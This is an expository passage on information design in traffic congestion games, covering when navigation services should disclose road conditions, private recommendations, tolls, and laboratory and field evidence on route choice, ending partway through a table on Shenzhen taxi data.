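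### Keeping to the rule

The gain in this example depends on the sender choosing the rule in advance and sticking to it. On a state-2 day, the average cost is 1.172 if the sender says "state 1" and 1 if it says "state 2". A sender who wants short journeys and decides day by day would therefore always tell the truth in state 2. Drivers would learn that "state 1" always means state 1 and would all take road 2 when they heard it, and the average cost would return to 1. A service that merely promises to be vague on some days has a reason to break its promise. An automated rule that the public can check would avoid this problem.

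Drivers must also know the rule. If they took the message literally, they would all take road 2 whenever they heard "state 1". The cost would be 2 on days when the message was wrong, and the average cost would be 1.207, much worse than either extreme. Announcing "a 71 per cent chance of state 1" would convey the same information without this risk.

### Finding the best rule on a large network

A city has many roads on which something can go wrong, so it has too many possible states for anyone to draw the cost surface. Full disclosure is a reasonable fallback. In *Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games*, Bhaskar, Cheng and colleagues (2015) proved that with affine costs, the expected cost under full disclosure is at most 4/3 of that under the best rule. The earlier comparison of full disclosure with no disclosure extends to every rule, because under any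 rule the flow on a given day costs at least as much as the system optimum for that day's true state. For other classes of cost functions, the price of anarchy for that class replaces 4/3.

Bhaskar and colleagues also proved that improving on this 4/3 guarantee is NP-hard, even with affine costs and a single origin and destination. An efficient method that did so would yield efficient methods for a large class of problems that researchers believe have none.

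In the proof, messages act as road closures. Suppose two copies of Braess's network, each with the free shortcut, stand side by side, and each has its own free entrance road. Every day exactly one road is blocked, which adds 1,000 to its cost. Each entrance is blocked on 45 per cent of days, and each of the ten roads inside the copies on 1 per cent.

With full disclosure, drivers can reach only one copy on 90 per cent of days. They all take its shortcut, and everyone's cost is 2. On the other days they can spread over both copies, which brings the average down to about 1.92.

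The sender can do better with two vague messages. It sends message A when the blockage is on the entrance to the second copy, the shortcut of the first copy, or one of the other four roads of the second copy. It sends message B in the same cases with the two copies swapped. After message A, the shortcut of the first copy has a blockage with probability 2 per cent, so its expected delay is 20 and nobody uses it. Everyone takes the two old routes through the first copy, which never have a blockage after message A, and the cost is 1.5. Message B does the same for the second copy.

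To choose messages well on such a network, the sender must know which roads are worth closing. Richard Cole, Yevgeniy Dodis and Tim Roughgarden had already shown that no efficient algorithm can approximate that problem within a factor smaller than 4/3 unless P = NP. They studied tolls that count as a cost to society and found that the best such tolls are either zero or so high that nobody uses the road.

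### Listing the roads in use

The hardness result is for worst-case networks. On series-parallel networks with affine costs and uncertain free-flow costs, full disclosure is best, so there is no need to compute a signal. For other networks, Griesbach and colleagues reduce the problem to listing the sets of roads that drivers might use.

Suppose two messages lead drivers to use the same set of roads, though in different proportions. With affine costs and known slopes, the flows and the cost change linearly with the belief as long as that set stays the same. If the sender merges the two messages, the new belief is an average of the old ones, and so are the new flows and cost. Merging therefore leaves the average cost unchanged, so the sender needs at most one message for each set of roads. Given a list of these sets, choosing the probabilities of the messages is a linear program, which computers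 can solve quickly even with many variables.

The earlier example with an upper, a middle and a lower road has five sets, so the program would have five messages. It would give positive probability to only two of them, one that sends everyone to the lower road and one that sends everyone to the upper road.

With two states, one can find the sets by raising the belief from 0 to 1 and recording the new set each time a road enters or leaves use. This is fast if there are few sets, but on some networks their number grows exponentially with the size of the network, even with two states. For parallel roads with several groups of drivers, Griesbach and colleagues give a method that runs in polynomial time when the numbers of groups and states are fixed. They also tried their approach on the road network of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, a standard test case in transport research.

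### When the uncertainty is about demand

A navigation service may know better than drivers how many people are travelling. In the opening example of *Information Design for Congestion Games with Unknown Demand*, the cost of one road equals its load and the cost of the other is always 5/6. Demand is 1 or 1/2 with equal probability. The average cost per potential driver, counting zero for anyone who stays at home, is 0.625 if the service discloses nothing and 0.542 if it fully discloses demand.

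If q is the probability of high demand, the cost curve in this example is 1/4 + 3q/4 up to q = 1/2 and 5/12 + 5q/12 beyond. The cost never falls as high demand becomes more likely, and the same is true on every network with one origin, one destination, affine costs and two demand levels. This makes the best rule easy to approximate. The sender can list the beliefs at which the cost reaches successive levels, each 1 per cent above the last. If a rule uses a belief between two of these, splitting it into its two neighbours raises the cost by at most 1 per cent. Searching only the rules that use listed beliefs therefore comes within 1 per cent of the best rule, and a longer list with smaller steps comes closer.

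Full disclosure of demand can raise the average trip cost on Braess's network. Suppose the shortcut is always free, and demand is 1 on three quarters of days and 3 on the rest, so half of all trips take place on each kind of day. Drivers who aren't told the demand expect it to be 2 on average, weighted by trips. At that level nobody gains from the shortcut, and drivers divide equally between the two old routes. Trips cost 1.5 on quiet days and 2.5 on busy ones, or 2 on average. If drivers learn the demand, they all take the shortcut on quiet days, which raises the cost on those days to 2, while the cost on busy days stays at 2.5. The average trip then costs 2.25, and the best policy is to disclose nothing.

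Such cases may be rare in practice. The same study ran its algorithm, which also lists sets of roads, on models of real road networks that are not series-parallel. Few sets occurred, so the computation was quick, and full disclosure was very often the best rule.

### Drivers who accept nearly the best route

All these calculations assume that drivers respond to even the smallest difference in expected cost. Massicot and Langbort (2024), in *On Network Congestion Reduction Using Public Signals Under Boundedly Rational User Equilibria*, let drivers take any route whose expected cost is within a tolerance ε of the lowest. Many flows are then possible for each belief, and the sender plans for the one with the highest total cost.

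When tolerances are small, the calculations for the exact equilibrium remain a fair guide. On parallel roads, drivers who tolerate a difference of ε lose at most ε on average compared with the exact equilibrium. On Braess's network, the loss can be 2ε. On a chain of such networks, drivers who cross the whole chain can lose much more, even if they take their quickest route, because less careful local drivers slow every link.

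Larger tolerances can change the best rule completely. In one example, with costs multiplied by ten so that they read as minutes, road 1 takes 15 + 5x minutes. Road 2 takes 16 + 2x minutes on half of all days and 20 minutes on the other half. For each road, x is the share of drivers on that road.

| Largest difference that drivers ignore | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 17 seconds | No disclosure |
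| 17 to 53 seconds | Partial disclosure |
| 53 to 60 seconds | Full disclosure |

No journey can take more than 20 minutes, and journeys already take that long when drivers are certain of the bad state. Tolerance therefore raises the middle of the sender's worst-case curve more than its ends. With enough tolerance, the curve lies above the line joining its ends, and full disclosure gives a lower worst-case time than no news. A sender who overestimates the tolerance may disclose fully when it would be better to say nothing, since drivers who respond exactly take 18.33 minutes on average without news and 18.57 with full disclosure.

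A second example shows that telling careless drivers more is not always better. Road 1 costs 1/2 plus its load, and road 2 costs its load plus a delay of 0 or 1, with equal probability.

| Tolerance | Worst cost, no disclosure | Worst cost, full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.125 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

An ordinary journey here costs about 1, so the last two rows describe drivers who would ignore a doubling of their travel time. These rows are counterexamples to any general rule linking tolerance to disclosure, but they have little bearing on real traffic. Massicot and Langbort show that disclosing nothing is always best when drivers are indifferent to all cost differences. Any flow can then occur, so the worst cost at each belief is the highest of a set of straight lines, which is a convex curve. This result assumes that the sender plans for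 the worst flow. A sender who expected tolerant drivers to stay on their usual roads would have a different cost curve.

### Signals combined with tolls

Public information and tolls together can lower the average cost even when neither does so alone. *Information Signalling with Concurrent Monetary Incentives in Bayesian Congestion Games*, by Ferguson, Brown and Marden, gives an example with two roads. Road 1 costs 1 plus its load, and road 2 costs its load plus a delay of 0 or 2, each with probability 1/2. Uninformed drivers split equally, which is the best split possible without knowing the delay, so a toll alone cannot help. If drivers learn the delay but face no toll, they all take whichever road is better that day, and the average cost is the same as without the information.

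| Policy | Average cost, excluding tolls |
|---|---|
| Neither, news alone or a toll alone | 1.5 |
| Full disclosure and a fixed toll of 0.5 on road 1 | 1.4375 |
| Full disclosure and a toll of 0.5 on the better road of the day | 1.375 |

The fixed toll keeps a quarter of drivers off road 1 on days when that road is the better one, as a planner would, but has no effect on other days. A toll that changes with the public signal works on both.

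Ferguson and colleagues prove that such tolls keep news from raising the average cost on any network, not only on parallel roads, if the toll on each road equals the marginal delay under the belief that each message produces. Each message then leads to the flow that a single controller with the same belief would choose, so the cost curve is concave, as it was for the haulier, and full disclosure is the best rule. In the earlier case where partial disclosure lowered the cost to 0.914, full disclosure with a toll of 1/2 on road 2 in state 1 lowers it to 0.875. Partial disclosure can therefore substitute for a toll when the sender cannot charge one, with the advantage that drivers pay nothing.

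Some senders can use only a few messages, for instance on a road sign. For parallel roads with polynomial costs, Ferguson and colleagues write the choice of a limited set of messages as an optimisation problem that existing software solves approximately. In their test with four roads and three states, full disclosure cut the average cost by 7.25 per cent and the best signal cut it by 8.67 per cent, so full disclosure achieved more than four fifths of the gain possible from signals alone. Combining tolls with the best signal saved more than either did alone.

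## When agents receive different information

A public signal reaches everyone, but few real signals are public. Some drivers use one navigation app, others use another or none, and an app can give two of its users different advice. Drivers then have to consider both the state of the roads and what others have heard, because both affect travel times.

### Equilibrium with several groups

Wu and colleagues divide the population into groups, each subscribing to its own information service. All agents know the joint probability distribution of states and signals. The signals may be accurate or useless, and they may be correlated. After receiving its signal, a group uses Bayes' rule to form a belief about the state and the other groups' signals. A Bayesian Wardrop equilibrium specifies a flow for each group after each signal it can receive, such that if members of a group take option o after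 signal t, no other option available to them has a lower expected cost given t.

With a public signal, we could replace each cost function by its expected value. This no longer works when agents receive different signals, because the load on a road can differ between days on which an agent receives the same signal. For an uninformed driver, the expected cost of a road is the average over days of its cost at that day's load.

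The equilibrium still minimises a potential if we treat each combination of group and signal as a separate population. For example, app users who hear "accident" and app users who hear "clear" count as two populations of equal size that travel on different days.

1. For each combination of a state and signals, take the ordinary potential at the resulting loads. Average these potentials, weighting each by the probability of its combination.
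2. Suppose that a small amount of one group switches from option o to option p after signal t. Loads change only on days when the group receives t. On each such day, the potential changes at the rate of p's cost minus o's cost.
3. The averaged potential therefore changes at the rate of Pr(t), the probability of the signal, times the difference between the expected costs of p and o given t.
4. Pr(t) is the same for every option, so it does not affect which option is cheapest. At a minimum of the averaged potential, no population can gain by switching, which is the equilibrium condition.

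An equilibrium therefore exists when costs are continuous. If costs strictly increase with load, the loads after each combination of signals are unique. Koessler and colleagues prove that if costs never fall as load rises but can stay constant, each group's expected cost after each signal is still the same in all equilibria. Step 3 relies on a common prior, because groups with different priors would weight the days differently.

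### When only some drivers hear the news

In the accident example, road 1 takes 20 + x minutes on a normal day and 20 + 3x minutes after an accident, where x is the share of drivers on it. Road 2 takes 20 + 2(1 − x) minutes. Accidents happen on one day in five. Suppose a share h of drivers learns each day whether there has been an accident, and the rest learn nothing.

If h is small, all informed drivers take road 1 on normal days and road 2 after an accident. Let u be the amount of uninformed drivers on road 1, which is the same every day. Road 1 then carries h + u on normal days and u after an accident. Uninformed drivers use both roads only if the expected times are equal:

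0.8(h + u) + 0.2 × 3u = 0.8 × 2(1 − h − u) + 0.2 × 2(1 − u).

This gives u = (10 − 12h)/17. The average journey is 20.635 + 0.518h minutes for informed drivers and 20.824 − 0.188h for the others.

| Share informed | Road 1, normal day | Road 1, after accident | Informed drivers (minutes) | Uninformed drivers (minutes) | All drivers (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 0.588 | 0.588 | 20.635 | 20.824 | 20.824 |
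| 0.1 | 0.618 | 0.518 | 20.687 | 20.805 | 20.793 |
| 0.2 | 0.647 | 0.447 | 20.739 | 20.786 | 20.776 |
| 4/15 or more | 0.667 | 0.400 | 20.773 | 20.773 | 20.773 |

The first informed drivers save 11 seconds per trip. Each additional informed driver adds traffic to the same road on the same days, so the advantage shrinks. Uninformed drivers also gain, because informed drivers avoid road 1 when it is slowest.

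At h = 4/15 the two roads take equally long in every state, so knowing the state no longer helps anyone. The loads on road 1 are then those under full disclosure, 2/(1 + 2) = 2/3 on normal days and 2/(3 + 2) = 2/5 after an accident. Wu and colleagues print the second formula for both states, evidently a misprint. The threshold is the difference between the two loads, 2/3 − 2/5 = 4/15. Only informed drivers can change roads in response to the state, so at least that many must be informed to produce both loads.

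Above the threshold, some informed drivers need not respond. If half of all drivers are informed, a mass of informed drivers anywhere from 0 to 0.233 can stay on road 1 after an accident, with uninformed drivers making up the rest of the 0.4 on that road. The loads and costs are the same in all these equilibria.

Wu and colleagues prove similar results for general networks with any number of information services. When drivers move from one service to another, the second service's advantage over the first never grows. Drivers with no service never have a lower expected cost than subscribers. If drivers choose their service freely, they settle on shares that minimise the equilibrium value of the potential, and everyone then has the same expected cost. In the accident example, every informed share from 4/15 to 1 minimises this value and gives all drivers the same expected cost.

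Because the potential is not the total cost, too many drivers may become informed when they are free to choose. In the earlier example, one road costs x² and the other x² + 1, and each is equally likely to be the better one. If a share h of drivers knows which road is better and takes it, while the rest divide equally between the two, the average cost is (3 − 2h + 3h²)/4. This reaches its minimum, the system optimum of 2/3, at h = 1/3. But informed drivers then have an expected cost of 0.444 and the others 0.778, so more drivers will want the information. Informed drivers have the lower expected cost until everyone is informed, when everyone's cost is 1, compared with 0.75 if nobody is informed.

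Wu and Amin (2019), in *Information Design for Regulating Traffic Flows under Uncertain Network State*, consider two roads, one of which runs through a neighbourhood. An authority wants to limit traffic on that road but can send information to only some drivers. It chooses the signal that minimises the average amount of traffic above a set limit. If accidents on the other road are rare enough, the best signal reveals no information. Otherwise, the authority achieves the lowest possible average excess once the share of drivers it can reach passes a threshold below 100%.

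The threshold can be small. In the accident example, suppose accidents happen on half of all days and the authority wants at most 45 per cent of drivers on road 2.

| Policy | Road 2, normal day | Road 2, after accident | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| Full disclosure to everyone | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.075 |
| Truth to 8 per cent of drivers | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.040 |

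The best public signal also gives an average excess of 0.04, but it has to leave some accidents unreported. It sometimes reveals an accident, and otherwise leaves drivers believing there is a 32 per cent chance that one has happened. When only 8 per cent of drivers receive the information, the authority can achieve the same average excess by always telling them whether there has been an accident.

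### Learning about more roads

Navigation apps also show drivers roads they had not known about. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, each group takes the lowest-cost route it knows. The informational Braess paradox occurs if one group learns of more roads, the other groups learn of none, and the first group's cost rises. If there is only one group, this is Braess's original paradox, except that drivers discover a road instead of a new one being built.

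One of their examples uses the network on which cars, vans and lorries had several equilibria. Multiplying its loads and costs by four gives round numbers, with x in thousands of vehicles:

| Road | Stage | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | x/2 |
| 2 | First | 3 + x |
| 3 | Second | 4x/3 |
| 4 | Second | 8 |
| 5 | Whole trip | x |

There are 13,000 commuters, who know roads 2, 3 and 5, and 4,000 taxi drivers, who know roads 1, 4 and 5. In equilibrium, 10,000 commuters use road 5, which takes 10 minutes. The other 3,000 use roads 2 and 3, which take 6 + 4 = 10 minutes, and the taxi drivers use roads 1 and 4, which take 2 + 8 = 10 minutes.

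Now the commuters learn about road 1. At the current loads, roads 1 and 3 together would take only 2 + 4 = 6 minutes, so commuters start using them. This slows road 1, and the taxis move to road 5. In the new equilibrium, 6,000 commuters take roads 1 and 3, which takes 3 + 8 = 11 minutes. The other 7,000 commuters share road 5 with all the taxis, and it also takes 11 minutes. Every journey is a minute longer, including those of the commuters who learned about road 1.

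A network is linearly independent if every route has a road that no other route uses. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a network with one origin and one destination excludes the paradox for all continuous cost functions that never fall with load if and only if it is linearly independent or consists of linearly independent networks joined end to end. Parallel roads meet this condition, and so do two pairs of parallel roads in series. Adding a direct road to the two pairs, as in the example, breaks the condition, because the network no longer splits into two stages and the route over roads 1 and 3 shares both its roads with other routes.

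The proof uses the fact that when total traffic falls on a linearly independent network, at least one route carries less traffic and none of that route's roads carries more. On other networks, drivers who change route can still slow the route they left. In the example, the commuters who gave up the route along roads 2 and 3 kept using road 3, and its load doubled.

The class is narrower than the series-parallel networks, where the original Braess paradox cannot occur. But a series-parallel network is enough if all groups but one already know every road and the remaining group learns the whole network. A computer can quickly check whether a network belongs to the narrower class. Acemoglu and colleagues expect few real road networks to qualify, so navigation apps could make congestion worse even for their own users. However, the worst-case ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is no higher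 than when everyone knows every road.

The theorem concerns only the drivers who learn. In the earlier example of cars and lorries, the lorries could use only the side road and had a cost of 1, while the cars on the main road had a cost of 1/2. The costs are the same if instead half of all drivers do not know about the main road. If these drivers discover it, everyone's cost becomes 2/3. The drivers who learned are better off, so no paradox has occurred, but the others' cost has risen from 1/2 to 2/3.

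### Private recommendations

A navigation service can also choose separately what to tell each user. *Convergence and Correlation in Large Games* (Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala, 2023) discusses an example by Das, Kamenica and Mirka, rescaled here to minutes. Road a takes 12 minutes on normal days and 24 after an accident, however many drivers use it. Road b takes 16 + 24y minutes when a share y of drivers uses it. Accidents happen on half of all days.

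The average journey takes 18 minutes under any public signal. Road b would take 40 minutes if everyone used it, so some drivers always use road a, and every driver's expected time therefore equals that of road a. A planner would send everyone by road a on normal days and move one sixth of drivers to road b after an accident, which lowers the average to 17 minutes 40 seconds.

The service can achieve this with private advice. After an accident, it picks one sixth of drivers at random and recommends road b to them. It recommends road a to everyone else, and to everyone on a normal day. Drivers advised to take road b know there has been an accident, and they follow the advice because road b takes 20 minutes and road a takes 24. Drivers advised to take road a put the probability of an accident at 5/11. They expect 17.5 minutes on road a and 17.8 on road b, so they also follow the advice.

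A Bayes correlated Wardrop equilibrium generalises this arrangement. Someone who knows the state, called a mediator, draws a flow y at random from a distribution that may depend on the state. The mediator then privately recommends option o to a randomly chosen amount yₒ of agents. The arrangement is an equilibrium if nobody gains by ignoring the advice when everyone else follows it. For all options o and p,

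E[yₒ cₒ] ≤ E[yₒ cₚ],

where E averages over the states and over the flows drawn in each. The factor yₒ appears because an agent is more likely to receive the advice "take o" on days when many others receive it too. With known costs and a fixed flow, the condition reduces to the product form of Wardrop's condition.

The concept covers every other way of informing agents, because a designer can replace any signal with a recommendation of the option the agent would choose after receiving it. An agent willing to choose that option after the signal will also be willing to follow the recommendation. A designer can therefore search over recommendations alone, and the best of them is at least as good as the best public signal. Koessler and colleagues also show that these equilibria are the limits of the corresponding equilibria in games with finitely many players, as the players become small.

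### A market that firms can enter

A market entry example from Koessler and colleagues shows how much private advice can be worth and what limits it. A population of firms with total size 1 decides whether to enter a market. If a share y enters, each entrant sells one unit at a price of 1 − y. All firms have the same production cost, which is 0 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4.

Under public information, firms enter until the price equals the expected cost, so total profit is 0 whatever the signal. Total profit is highest when half of the firms enter if the cost is 0 and none enter if it is 1. It is then 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16.

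Recommendations cannot achieve that outcome. A firm advised to stay out would believe that the cost was 0 with probability 3/5, in which case entering would earn 1/2. If the cost were 1, no other firm would enter, so the price would be 1 and the firm would break even. It would therefore enter.

The best advice that firms will follow sends in three quarters of them when the cost is 0 and one quarter when it is 1. A firm with the advice to stay out then thinks either cost equally likely. It would earn 1/4 by entering if the cost was 0 and lose 1/4 if it was 1, so it has no reason to enter. A firm with the advice to enter thinks the cost is 0 with probability 9/10 and expects to earn 1/5. Total profit is

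3/4 × 3/4 × 1/4 − 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/8.

Some firms enter on high-cost days and lose money. Their entry lowers the price that a firm would get if it ignored the advice to stay out, which makes that advice credible. They accept the risk of a loss because they cannot tell high-cost days from profitable ones.

| Information | Total profit |
|---|---|
| Any public signal | 0 |
| Best private recommendations | 1/8 |
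| Best outcome if firms could be directed | 3/16 |

To do this, the mediator can divide the firms into four equal groups and recommend entry to three randomly chosen groups when the cost is 0, and to one randomly chosen group when the cost is 1. The resulting loads are the only equilibrium loads because the price strictly falls as firms enter.

In this example the mediator uses a fixed share of entrants in each state and varies only who they are. Koessler and colleagues show that a fixed split is enough when there are two options with affine, increasing costs and the aim is to minimise total cost. It may not be enough for other aims. In the earlier example, road b passes a school and always costs 1/3, while road a costs 0 normally and 1 after an accident. Suppose accidents happen on half of all days and the nuisance at the school is √y when a share y of drivers passes it, so the first few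 cars matter most. With a fixed split, the council does best by sending half the drivers past the school after every accident and none on other days, which gives an average nuisance of 0.354. A public signal that sends everybody past the school on a quarter of days, and nobody on the others, lowers it to 0.25.

### When the costs are known

Even when costs are known, a mediator can randomise over who goes where. Koessler and colleagues (2023) prove that this achieves nothing when the potential is convex, as it is in congestion games whose costs never fall with load. Let total demand be 1, y the random flow that the mediator draws, and w any Wardrop equilibrium.

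1. Take the condition E[yₒ cₒ(y)] ≤ E[yₒ cₚ(y)], multiply it by wₚ and add over all o and p. The result is E[Σ cₒ(y) yₒ] ≤ E[Σ cₒ(y) wₒ]. Agents who follow the advice do at least as well as if they divided themselves according to w without listening.
2. Because the potential P is convex, P(w) ≥ P(y) + Σ cₒ(y)(wₒ − yₒ) for every y. By step 1 the sum is zero or positive on average, so P(w) ≥ E[P(y)].
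3. But w minimises P, so P(y) is never below P(w). The two must be equal with probability 1, which means that every flow the mediator draws is itself a Wardrop equilibrium.

All Wardrop equilibria in such a game have the same costs, so the advice cannot change anyone's cost. The proof requires only that agents do at least as well by following the advice as by always taking any one option, so Koessler and colleagues extend it to agents who learn by trial and error. If these agents' average cost falls over time to that of the best single option in hindsight, their flows approach the set of Wardrop equilibria.

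The result fails without convexity. On the platform that becomes more valuable as people join and then becomes crowded, staying away pays 1 and every equilibrium gives a total payoff of 1. Suppose the platform divides its users into two halves and each day invites the first half, the second half or nobody, with equal probability. Users with an invitation know that half the population will join, so joining pays 2 and they accept. For users without one, it is equally likely that nobody will join or that the other half will. Joining would pay them 0 or 2, which averages 1, so they may as well stay away. The total payoff rises to 4/3 on average. But the users could also all ignore the invitations and play one of the old equilibria.

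### When advice can reach the system optimum

Private advice achieves the system optimum in the example with roads a and b, but not in the market. The difference depends on how uncertain agents are. Suppose road 1 costs b₁ + x and road 2 costs b₂ + (1 − x), where x is the share of drivers on road 1. Let g = b₂ − b₁ be the free-flow advantage of road 1, which varies from day to day with mean m ≥ 0 and variance σ².

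1. If both roads stay in use, the optimum puts x = 1/2 + g/4 on road 1, and road 1 is then quicker than road 2 by g/2.
2. Drivers with the advice to take road 2 follow it if road 1 is no quicker on average over the days on which they receive that advice. Weighting each day by the number of drivers who receive it gives E[(1/2 − g/4) × g/2] ≤ 0.
3. This simplifies to E[g²] ≥ 2m. Since E[g²] = σ² + m², the condition is σ² ≥ 2m − m².

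*Strategic Information Platforms in Transportation Networks*, by Tavafoghi, Shetty and colleagues, analyzes advice to drivers choosing between two roads. Drivers advised to take road 1 always do so. If the roads are equally good on average, advice can always produce the optimum. The larger one road's average advantage, the more its condition must vary before drivers will follow advice to take the other.

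An example from Ambrogio and colleagues can be set exactly on the boundary. When empty, Road 1 takes 20 minutes, and Road 2 takes 12 or 24 minutes with equal probability. Traffic adds 10 minutes times the share of drivers on that road.

| Condition of road 2 | Drivers with advice to take road 1 | Road 1 (minutes) | Road 2 (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 30% | 23 | 19 | 20.2 |
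| Obstructed | 60% | 26 | 28 | 26.8 |

A driver advised to take road 1 believes there is a 2/3 probability that road 2 is obstructed, and expects either road to take 25 minutes. The average journey takes 23.5 minutes, compared with 24 under full disclosure or none. If the time on an empty road 2 varied by less than 6 minutes either way around its mean of 18, drivers advised to take road 1 would do better to ignore the advice.

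Ambrogio and colleagues generalise the test to networks with one origin and one destination, affine costs and uncertain free-flow costs, where the loads determine the flow on every route, as they do on linearly independent networks. If the optimum uses every route in every state, private advice can produce it if and only if drivers advised to take one route would not expect to save time by taking any other. The advice can also be fair, meaning that in each state every driver has the same chance as any other of receiving each recommendation. One way to do this is to place the drivers around a circle, divide it into arcs of the right sizes for the day's state, and rotate the arcs by a random amount.

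Competing services may not keep giving such advice. On a day when road 2 is clear, a driver who knows this can save 4 minutes by taking it instead of road 1. In the example, a driver who always knew the state would average 22.5 minutes, a minute less than users of the optimal service. A rival that always revealed the state would therefore attract users, and if everyone joined it, the average would return to 24 minutes. Tavafoghi and colleagues prove for their two-road model that competing platforms all reveal everything they know and charge nothing for it, and they show that drivers can be worse off than with a single platform.

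### Sharing the road with a fleet

*Bayesian Equilibria of Heterogeneous Non-Atomic Routing Games with Private Information* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and colleagues, 2026) studies a network shared by independent drivers and a coordinated fleet, such as a delivery company's vans. A coordinator directs the fleet to minimise its expected total travel time, while each independent driver minimises their own expected travel time. The coordinator and the independent drivers all know the prior over the state and receive private, possibly different, messages about it.

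In their example, the fleet and the independent drivers each have size 1. Road 1 costs 4x + W, where W is 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, and road 2 costs 8x. The fleet's coordinator learns nothing about W. Each independent driver receives message 1 or message 2. If W is 0, half of them receive each message. If W is 1, two thirds receive message 1, so message 1 is weak evidence that road 1 is slow.

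In equilibrium, the coordinator sends 2/3 of the fleet on road 1. Among the independent drivers, 5/12 of those who receive message 1 and 11/12 of those who receive message 2 take road 1.

| W | Total load on road 1 | Total load on road 2 | Cost of each road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 5.33 |
| 1 | 5/4 | 3/4 | 6 |

The same loads would result if there were no fleet and all drivers knew W. As in the accident example, drivers with some information can adjust the loads for everyone. They also cancel out the coordinator's attempt to reduce congestion, because independent drivers fill any room the fleet leaves on a road.

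Ambrogio and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if costs are convex and never fall with load. The proof replaces all the independent drivers with one fictitious player who minimises the expected potential, given what the coordinator's fleet does. This leaves a game between the coordinator and the fictitious player, to which a standard existence theorem applies.

The equilibrium is unique if costs are also strictly increasing and satisfy 2c′(x) > f c″(x) on every road, where x is the total load, f is the fleet's part of it, and c′ and c″ are the first and second derivatives of the cost. Affine costs with positive slopes satisfy this condition. With costs proportional to x⁴, the condition becomes f < 2x/3, so it fails on any road where the fleet makes up two thirds or more of the traffic. The condition may not be necessary, so the equilibrium could still be unique when it fails.

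## How people respond in experiments

The theory assumes that people interpret public information correctly, choose the option with the lowest cost and together reach the equilibrium. Experimenters test these assumptions by paying volunteers to choose repeatedly between options whose costs rise as more people choose them. Traffic researchers compare the theory with the routes that real vehicles take. In the laboratory, groups come close to the predicted split on average, but their choices keep fluctuating around it, and these fluctuations can be larger than the effects of the information.

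### Two roads and eighteen people

Selten, Chmura and colleagues ran twelve experimental sessions in Bonn for *Commuters route choice behaviour* (2007). In each session, 18 people chose between a main road and a side road in 200 rounds. The trip took 6 + 2n units of time on the main road and 12 + 3n on the side road, where n is the number of people who chose that road. Participants earned 40 points minus their travel time in every round.

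If 12 of the 18 players take the main road and 6 take the side road, the trip takes 30 units of time on either road. This is the Wardrop split, and it is also a Nash equilibrium, since anyone who switched would need 32 or 33 units. The system optimum puts 7 people on the side road and reduces the group's total travel time by only one unit. In six sessions people saw only their own travel time after each round, and in the other six they saw the times on both roads.

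| | All settle on a road | All randomise | Observed, own time shown | Observed, both times shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number on the side road | 6 | 5.72 | 5.98 | 6.06 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 0 | 1.98 | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| Road changes per round | 0 | 7.8 | 4.82 | 4.27 |

The average number of people on the side road was within 0.17 of 6 in every session, so on average the groups were at the equilibrium, not the optimum. But the number fluctuated until the last round, and people had still not sorted themselves into regular users of each road. They changed roads much less often than they would have in an equilibrium where everyone randomised.

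These swings increase total travel time, which is a quadratic function of the split. Each unit of variance adds 5 units to the group's total, so a standard deviation of 1.78 adds about 0.9 to an average trip of 30, or 3 per cent. Showing people the times on both roads reduced the swings a little, perhaps because they no longer had to try the other road to learn its travel time.

Participants who often switched roads earned less in every session. Selten and colleagues classed 44 per cent of participants as direct responders, who tended to switch roads after a bad trip. Another 14 per cent were contrary responders, who tended to switch after a good trip, presumably because they expected others to crowd onto the same road. The rest showed no clear pattern.

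### A harder network

With only two roads, people can find the equilibrium by trial and error. In *Route vs. Segment*, Mak, Gisches and Rapoport (2014) tested a network of eight overlapping routes, each with three segments. The cost of each segment increased linearly with its load, as in 7x + 2. Ten groups of 18 people played 50 rounds. At equilibrium, six routes are in use, each with a cost of 100, and there are more than three billion ways to assign 18 people to them.

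Five groups committed to a whole route at the start of each round. The other five chose one segment at a time and saw how many people had reached each junction. Both conditions have the same equilibrium, and average use of each route approached the prediction early on in both. The observed distribution did not differ significantly from the predicted one in a statistical test. This is weak evidence that they match, because some predicted numbers are as low as one or two people and the test would miss moderate differences.

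The average trip cost about 113 when people committed to a route in advance and 111 when they chose it segment by segment, compared with a prediction of 100. People who saw the arrivals responded to them and switched routes less from round to round (24.4 times on average, against 28.5 for those who did not see them), but the average number of people on each route was much the same. About 40 per cent of participants were still changing routes between rounds at the end.

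Mak and colleagues fit these choices with a simple learning model. In the model, people tend to choose routes that would have had lower costs in the previous round, especially routes that would have been better than the one they took, and they also tend to stay on the same route. Switching to lower-cost routes quickly evens out the costs. The tendency to stay, which grew stronger over the session, then steadies the traffic.

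### Routes of real drivers

Under Wardrop's condition, every driver takes a quickest route. Zhu and Levinson (2015) tested this in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, using satellite tracking to follow the cars of Minneapolis–St. Paul residents for eight to thirteen weeks. Only 34 per cent of trips followed the quickest route exactly, and only 13.5 per cent of commutes, which are usually longer, did. Counting routes that differ from the quickest by up to a tenth raises the figures to 40 and 21.7 per cent. In a 2010 survey of the same area, Tang, Levinson and Cheng also found that most travellers took paths longer than the shortest.

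However, about half of the trips took less than 30 seconds longer than the quickest route, and almost 90 per cent took less than five minutes longer. Some of the extra time may reflect other things drivers care about, such as a coffee stop or a more pleasant road. An equilibrium in which people ignore small time savings therefore fits the data better than the exact equilibrium does. But a tolerance of five minutes predicts little about traffic, since in the commuter example it allows very different loads on the direct road.

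Loads may still be close to equilibrium when individual routes are not. Yildirimoglu and Kahraman (2018), in *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium*, used about 190,000 taxi trips with passengers in Shenzhen, China. They estimated the travel time on each road from the taxi data and assigned every trip its best route under each of three rules. They then compared the predicted and actual loads at each junction by fitting a straight line. A perfect prediction would give a slope and a fit (R²) of 1.

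| Rule for choosing each trip's route | Trips that match it within 10% | Slope | Fit of loads (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickest on empty roads | 37.6% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
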